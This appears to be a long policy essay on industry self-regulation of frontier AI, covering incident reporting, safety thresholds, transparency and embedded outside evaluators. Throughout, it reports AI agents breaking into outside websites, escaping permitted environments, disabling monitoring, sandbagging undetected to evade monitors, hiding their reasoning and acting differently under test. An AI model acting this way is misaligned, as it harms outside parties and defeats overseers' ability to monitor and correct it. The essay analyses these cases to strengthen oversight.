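The absence of deaths doesn't settle the question, since Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time either. The accident mattered because it wrecked a reactor, frightened the public and changed the prospects of every operator. American regulators approved no new nuclear plant for more than 30 years afterward.

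The break-in had a much smaller effect on AI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in the investigation. By November, OpenAI was selling a new flagship model. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

Some of the mechanism is nevertheless visible. An OpenAI spokesman said that California was singling the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Union Carbide's chairman said much the same after Bhopal: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." A company at fault benefits from spreading the blame, so either statement alone is weak evidence. Agreement from rivals is stronger evidence, and so far it is mixed.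 Google and Anthropic have joined OpenAI in planning a standards body, but Meta's Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Governments have also begun to respond to one company's failures by proposing rules for every company. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian website for Medicare statistics. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) says this prompted the Australian government's November plan for six legal duties on every frontier developer, including rapid reporting of incidents. The plan is not yet law, and *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the government had set no date for introducing a bill.

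The break-in is harder to credit for the joint proposals that followed it. The employees' petition appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, but organisers had probably begun gathering its more than a thousand signatures before the admission. In April, Anthropic had alarmed the White House by disclosing how well its Mythos model could find security flaws, and on June 4 it had called for a way to pause AI development. Hassabis proposed a testing body in July, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The break-in may have sped up their cooperation, but rapid gains in model capabilities were already leading them to work together.

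The companies hope to launch their planned organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A January launch would come about six months after the break-in, which is faster than INPO was set up. But the companies originally wanted federal oversight, and gave that up when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody has said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules, and in that respect it looks more like Responsible Care in 1989 than INPO.

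The break-in is best described as a warning. It harmed outsiders, so it was more than a near miss, but it has not yet made rivals treat one another's safety as their own problem.

### If the first disaster is irreversible

Even if industries in the past did need a disaster before they regulated themselves well, waiting for one would be a terrible plan for AI. The chemical industry survived Bhopal and could improve afterwards. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped somebody start a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity, there might be nobody able to set up an industry body afterwards.

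The usual reply is that near misses can teach the same lesson as a disaster. Altman made a similar argument in September, saying that accidents were unavoidable and that the industry should report them openly and learn quickly, and might then avoid the catastrophic ones. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model, so there should be incidents to learn from before release.

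Suppose ten near misses happen for every disaster, in random order, and each near miss has a probability q of making the industry fix the underlying problem. The chance that the disaster comes before the fix is 1/(1 + 10q). If nobody learns from near misses, q is zero and the disaster is certain to come first. For an industry to learn, somebody has to notice the near miss, the company has to report it, and its rivals have to act. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening, q is about one-half and the disaster comes first 16 percent of the time. Even if every near miss led to a fix, the disaster would come first 9 percent of the time, which is far too often if it can't be undone.

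Older industries often failed at the second step. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned his colleagues about the mistake, but no warning reached the operators of Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain on the approach to an airport near Washington. United told its own pilots about the hazard, but six weeks later a TWA flight hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. That crash led to the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for pilots, so even aviation's near-miss reporting, the best model for this reply, took a disaster to create.

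AI developers have plenty of incidents to report. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of agents misbehaving, though many may be trivial. Such incidents could become harder to notice. Boone reports that in October OpenAI found that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a model were capable enough to hide its conduct until it could succeed, there might be no warning.

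Lawsuits can also discourage reporting. Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosure about disabled monitoring against it, which gives other developers reason to fear that candour will leave them worse off than companies that stay quiet. Aviation protects people who promptly report honest mistakes. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that reports an escape the day it happens without protecting one that tests dangerous models carelessly.

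Near misses are therefore a partial substitute for a disaster, and the stronger precautions have to be in place before either occurs. Asilomar is evidence that argument can persuade experts to adopt such precautions, but its pause was short and did not harm anyone's business.

The condition is partly met. Developers have had a public warning, which has brought lawsuits and possibly hastened plans for a joint authority, but it has not changed the industry the way Three Mile Island changed nuclear power. The condition would count as met without a catastrophe if the authority opened in 2027 with Meta as a member and made a developer delay a model because of an incident at a rival. It would count as missing if the plan lapsed as attention moved on, or if developers stopped publicly reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

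## Agreed technical standards to be held to

Without a common measure, nobody can rank a scheme's members or prove that one of them has broken the rules, so each firm judges its own compliance. INPO could embarrass the executives of a badly run plant because it graded every plant on the same scale. A joint authority could fairly delay a dangerous model only if it could show that the model had broken a precise rule.

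Suppose five developers promise not to release a model that gives hackers "significant" help. One holds back a model, and a rival then releases one that seems just as capable. The rival may sincerely believe its model's help isn't significant, and the first developer can't prove otherwise. Slow detection of cheating makes a pact harder to keep, but a vague rule does more damage because firms may miss real cheating and also retaliate against honest rivals.

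### Procedures and results

A management standard requires a firm to have certain procedures, such as a written emergency plan, while a performance standard requires it to reach a certain result, such as keeping emissions below a limit. Responsible Care's rules were management standards. Firms can agree on such rules more easily because companies with very different technology can all write a plan, and an auditor can check that it exists.

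Safety frameworks set standards for both procedures and outcomes, but outsiders can mostly verify only the procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, commits the company to a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy, and the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The clearest performance standards come from xAI, now SpaceXAI. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on an in-house biology and chemistry test and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

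These limits are precise but not strict. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, an attacker would probably get one within 14 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may refuse some questions no matter how often someone asks. Still, an outsider with the test questions could show that xAI had broken its rule, which is much harder when a rule refers to "meaningful" help.

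Microsoft reasonably defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young, since a badly chosen number could lead a company to approve a dangerous model. But qualitative thresholds leave interpretation to a company that wants to release its product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the leading American companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers.

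### One model under seven frameworks

METR compared the policies of 12 companies in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

The table summarises how seven companies treat hacking. Anthropic's entry comes from its July 2026 policy and the others from METR's comparison, so some wording may have changed since. The last column applies each rule to an invented model. This model finds an unknown flaw in a popular, fully updated browser and writes a working attack, with guidance at two points from a moderately skilled user. A team of experts would have needed two weeks for the same work.

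| Company | Hacking threshold | What follows | The invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Safeguards before release | Probably crosses |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Attacks many well-protected critical systems through unknown flaws with no human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development too | Doesn't cross |
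| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security and deployment safeguards | Depends on an estimate of harm |
| Meta | Cheaply or quickly exploits unknown flaws that would take experts a month or more | Development stops if Meta can't reduce the risk | Doesn't cross |
| Microsoft, "High" | Gives less skilled attackers meaningful help with highly destructive attacks | Decisions about safeguards | Probably crosses |
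| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled user find valuable new flaws and automate attacks, beyond what existing tools allow | Safeguards | Crosses, unless existing tools do as well |
| Anthropic | None in its table of thresholds | Nothing under that table | No threshold to cross |
| SpaceXAI | No numerical limit; compares models with a human professional | Ordinary refusals while models remain below that level | Unclear |

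The same model would therefore need new safeguards at Amazon and probably at OpenAI and Microsoft, but not under Meta's rule or Anthropic's table. Meta's rule is the easiest to apply because it specifies a length of time. If the experts had needed five weeks instead of two, the model could have crossed Meta's threshold.

Anthropic takes hacking seriously. Its documentation for Mythos 5.1 says it limits direct access to the model to vetted users and assesses its models under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its 2025 policy listed hacking as a danger that needed more investigation before the company set a threshold, partly because the same skills help defenders. But a rival could not point to a line in the threshold table to accuse Anthropic of releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

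### Help compared with what?

The frameworks also differ on the baseline, meaning the tools an attacker would have without the new model. For biological weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon counts only help beyond existing tools, and Meta counts only what its model would uniquely make possible.

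Suppose a novice's chance of making a known pathogen is 1 percent with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with the AI models already on sale, and 12 percent with a new model. The new model multiplies that chance by 12 compared with the 2021 tools, which should cross OpenAI's threshold, but by only 1.2 compared with the models already on sale. A company using the second comparison could reasonably release it without extra safeguards.

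Measuring each new model's danger against the models already on the market can hide a large total increase. If six releases in a row each raise a novice attacker's chances of success by a factor of 1.2, the danger roughly triples, although no single release looks important. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it requires a developer whose model adds almost nothing to the danger to pay for safeguards while the attacker uses a rival's model. Developers therefore have a good reason to agree on one baseline, and a joint standard could set it without settling any difficult scientific question.

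### OpenAI's use of its own threshold

The best public example of a developer applying a threshold is OpenAI's handling of Astra. On August 7, 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. It judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days later, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

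The rule clearly affected what the company did, and the work took a lot of computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring of models added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

OpenAI also had to interpret its own rule. The Critical threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI cautiously applied the Critical label, but another company could have called the model High from the same results. OpenAI was also planning to change the rule while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was already rewriting the framework. New dangers may well have made that necessary, but a member of a joint scheme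 couldn't be free to change the rules on its own.

### Why agreement is hard

Tests of AI models quickly become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and a successor scored 76 percent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so that test can't show how much further Astra's ability goes.

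OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen ExploitBench's answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. The new test avoided that problem, but Astra's score could be compared with a rival's only if the rival ran the same test. To avoid both problems, a joint body would have to keep writing secret questions and give them to every developer at the same time.

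Results also depend on how testers prompt and equip a model and how many attempts they allow. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but one who allows ten has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Only seven of the 12 policies in METR's comparison addressed how to bring out a model's full abilities.

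Models may soon make this problem worse by hiding what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. The company stressed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But a standard that relies on test scores would need some way to tell an incapable model from one that is deliberately underperforming.

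The hardest problem is working out how much danger a given score represents. Nuclear inspectors can check their grades against decades of data on shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses, but AI developers have no comparable data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain" because historical and experimental data are lacking.

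More years without a disaster would be weaker evidence of safety than one might hope. If 30 frontier models each operated for a year without a catastrophe, a statistician still could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a yearly risk of almost 10 percent per model. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Hacking is a better place to start because attacks happen every day, so investigators could learn which models criminals use and whether models above a certain score make a difference.

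For now, even careful developers rely on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its assessments of one research threshold were more subjective than it would like. Between February and July it published five versions of its policy, revising or clarifying its automated research threshold twice. It concedes in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Google DeepMind added a lower tier of early-warning levels in April. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the update an improvement but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement.

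Judgement can be enough without a precise technical standard if the same people judge everyone. INPO's inspectors had no formula for the probability of a meltdown, yet chief executives took the inspectors' grades seriously. Anthropic similarly suggests in its policy that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Until governments set this up, standards bodies and auditors could do it voluntarily.

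### Work on common standards

The industry's work has so far concentrated on shared methods. In a report on managing cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws, the techniques and the likely damage. Companies that did this would describe a danger in the same terms, but could still disagree about how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI also says it is working with industry partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. That scale would be a performance standard, though a modest one.

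Government institutes have more experience of testing several companies' models. CAISI, the US institute, has voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, but it can't compel a developer to submit a model. Its tests and those of the UK's AI Security Institute don't yet correspond to the companies' thresholds. Both institutes judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be behind the strongest closed models, but neither result shows whether it had crossed OpenAI's or Amazon's threshold.

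In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared companies' safety frameworks with existing international standards and found that the standards were often abstract, were not written for frontier AI and did not keep pace with it. They recommended combining the standards' systematic approach to risk with the frameworks' attention to specific dangers.

Work on technical standards has begun. FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Gealy was editing an ISO/IEC document on benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He was also editing a preliminary item on the safety of AI models and helping to edit a European standard on AI risk management. An agreed way to run a test would make scores comparable, but developers would still have to agree on a pass mark.

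California's SB 53 supplies one common definition of catastrophic risk. It covers any risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic addresses that definition in separate compliance documents but uses the term in its plain meaning in its own policy, so its voluntary standard differs from the legal one.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

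In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the most ambitious plan, an American testing body that would examine leading AI models before their developers released them. The industry would pay most of its costs, because the body would need expert staff and a great deal of computing power. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

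Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokers but is itself overseen by a federal agency. According to Stan's summary of the reports, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The founders hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no public sign of a launch.

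These functions fit the gaps in the present frameworks fairly well. If a certified auditor ran the same test on every company's models, developers would no longer choose their own tests. It isn't clear whether the authority would set pass marks or only describe good testing. If it only described good testing, a developer could comply fully and still release a model that its rivals considered dangerous, much as a chemical company could comply with Responsible Care and keep polluting.

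The founders do not include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Nvidia or any Chinese developer. Nobody has said publicly on what terms these companies could join. Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) doubted whether the body could win broad acceptance in the industry and settle how to divide the work with government regulators.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere's framework covers matters such as malware and discrimination, but METR found no capability thresholds in it. A standard based on the founders' own frameworks would require Cohere to build a testing programme that its largest competitors already have.

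The cost of testing could also favour large companies. If certifying a model cost $50 million, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annual revenue as of July, while a company earning $500 million would pay 10%. The authority could set its fees by revenue, much as INPO sets its dues by fleet size. Under Anthropic's policy, smaller developers should be spared unnecessary burdens. Any exemption should depend on what a model can do, though, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

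Gomez's criticism is strongest if the founders write the rules alone and customers or governments then start to require certification. It would be much weaker if smaller companies could vote on the standards and see how every model scored, including the founders' own.

Frontier AI developers have no agreed technical standards. They worry about similar dangers, but they have no common threshold, baseline or test, and a firm can still decide for itself whether it has broken its own rules. The condition would be partly met if the three founders adopted one test and one pass mark for hacking and let an outside body run the test. It would be fully met if Meta and a leading Chinese developer accepted the same arrangement for several dangers. It would remain unmet if an authority began with standards for procedures alone.

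## Conduct that outsiders can see

Standards are of little use unless outsiders can find out whether a firm follows them. Customers, investors, journalists and regulators can reward careful developers only if they can distinguish them from careless ones.

Customers can give developers a reason to be careful even if they sometimes misjudge them. Suppose being careful costs a developer 5 percent of its revenue, and customers will pay 8 percent more to a developer they believe is careful. If customers judge each developer correctly with probability a, a careful one earns the extra 8 percent with probability a, and a careless one earns it by mistake with probability 1 − a. Being careful therefore adds 8(2a − 1) percent to expected revenue, which is zero if customers guess at random and covers the cost only if a is above about 0.81.

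### A public record of pollution

The Toxic Release Inventory, the government database behind King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, largely solved this problem for American factories. Congress created it in 1986, after the leak at Bhopal and a smaller one at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. A factory that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much it released into the air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each plant's figures.

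Publishing the data put pressure on the companies. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the first release, in June 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

The inventory is flawed because factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a pound of a mild chemical counts the same as a pound of a deadly one. But frontier AI has no equivalent, because developers mostly choose what to report and how to measure it.

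An AI equivalent would need to cover what happens inside each company, whether or not it releases a model. Every quarter, a developer could report the date its staff began using its strongest model, how many hours its AI agents worked, how much of that work its monitors covered, and how often an agent broke out of its permitted environment.

Breakouts are harder to count than pounds of arsenic, because a developer can report only those it notices. Suppose one developer's agents break out 100 times a year and the developer catches 80 percent, while a rival's agents break out 200 times and the rival catches 20 percent. The first reports 80 breakouts and the second reports 40, so the more dangerous company looks twice as safe. An outsider can correct for this by staging breakouts and measuring what share each company's monitors catch. Dividing the reported numbers by these catch rates would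 give the true figures of 100 and 200.

### What outsiders can and can't see

Outsiders can examine released models most easily, since anyone who pays for access can test them. Even here, evaluators often depend on the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' ability to act on their own. METR produced only three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models with downloadable weights. The other 12 covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

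System cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models, are less informative because the developer decides which tests to describe. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of passing any one safety test. If the developer runs five independent tests, it has an 83 percent chance of at least one pass, and it can publish only that result. A reader who doesn't know about the unpublished tests would draw the wrong conclusion.

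Outsiders mostly cannot see internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and testing the model cannot reveal those. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies may use their best models internally for long periods to speed up research while regulators see nothing.

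Training choices are nearly as hard for outsiders to see. For its transparency index, Stanford asked OpenAI how it acquired the data for its models. OpenAI replied that it used public information, material from partners, and information from users and its own trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored that answer 0.

### Warnings from staff

Employees see much of what outsiders can't, so their warnings could be an early sign of trouble. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 29, 2026) described emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out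 on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, and acted promptly on flaws that outside researchers reported. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that he also admitted OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its research. He didn't dispute the emails in that reply. The emails don't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the attack, but the public learned about the warnings only after the attack.

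The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's systems had been involved in more worrying incidents than its rivals'. Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed breakouts too. These counts can't show which company's agents behave worst, because outsiders don't know how many incidents each company missed.

In October, three safety employees fired by OpenAI said the company had punished them for speaking out (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before talking to a journalist.

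Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), and he thought the company was not cautious enough. Readers of those reports could not have known about his doubts, if he had them at the time.

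### Scoring companies against their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration into a detailed rubric. It scores all 16 companies that signed, using the evidence each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

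A zero here means that a company published no adequate evidence. It may have excellent but undisclosed security, or it may have none. The top score deserves the same caution. Within about a year of getting it, OpenAI had the industry's best-known safety failure, and independent researchers had found bugs that let them read its employees' internal messages. One company's failures don't discredit the scoring method, but rewarding publication favours companies that write well about safety.

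Stanford's index measures how open AI developers are, not whether they keep their promises. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stanford changed many of the questions between those years, so some of the fall may be due to the new ones being harder.

An evaluator with inside access can check the evidence behind a company's claims as well as whether the company has published them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

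In November METR did the same for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote public and private versions of the report, and only the private one showed how close it thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording made a close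 call sound settled, though it wasn't false.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started.

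Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto them but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

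OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The table lists the terms of all five arrangements.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk, including how much AI speeds up research | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
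| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

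OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the other terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests for access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

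NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worker like the two who wrote to OpenAI's executives would probably hesitate to approach an assessor on those terms.

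OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired employees, had been the technical contact for two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

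### Are the assessors informed outsiders?

King and Lenox suggested leaving penalties to "informed outsiders", and METR, in its work at Anthropic, is the best informed assessor so far. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

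METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. An INPO inspection of a single nuclear site took about 20 people five or six weeks. If the whole team worked throughout, that is 100 to 120 person-weeks, roughly four times as much. INPO also had an established method, while METR was still inventing its own.

METR's independence is harder to judge. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR still can't act as a check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest, and that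 Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

METR's reviews suggest that these ties haven't stopped it from criticizing developers. It told Anthropic that a risk report didn't support its own conclusion, and later that the company might have passed a warning threshold. But the public can't see whether METR left out more serious findings.

METR's review of AI developers gives some reason to wonder how much outsiders can see. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without permission, though they couldn't have made such an operation hard to stop. The companies could not veto the final publication, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information.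 METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

That was a reasonable concession to get four rivals to take part in a pilot, but it removed what made the Toxic Release Inventory useful. A customer or investor could read the whole assessment without learning which company had the weakest controls.

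### When secrecy is justified

Some secrecy protects the public, because a full description of a developer's defences would help thieves steal its models, and a detailed account of a dangerous test could help somebody make a weapon. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance.

In the November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That is partly a safety concern, since publishing an effective way to automate AI research would make the race faster. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would give the same reason, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

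The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The NRC's inspectors at each American nuclear plant had better access, since they could at least read INPO's confidential reports.

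The law behind the Toxic Release Inventory handles trade secrets more neatly. A factory may withhold a chemical's exact name, but it must still report the amount and the general class of chemical, and justify the secret to the Environmental Protection Agency, which can reject the claim. AI developers currently decide on their own redactions. An outside body with security clearance could decide instead, without making dangerous information public.

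Kierans and colleagues argue that openness would also benefit developers. Judges, lawyers and insurers told nuclear security researchers that good records of a company's safety decisions could reduce its liability and make it easier to insure. Such records probably help only when they show that the company took care, since California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it.

### Models that are harder to watch

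Better access to companies won't be enough if the companies can't see what their models are doing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. They increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when told to do so. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

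Volkswagen caused a similar problem on purpose when it built diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the open road, which supports Apollo's case for watching models at work inside the company as well as in tests. But the researchers could measure exhaust directly, while Apollo's team depends partly on reading a model's reasoning. One of the four claims the team will examine is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable at all. If it would not be, records of how often agents misbehave will become less reliable as the agents become more capable.

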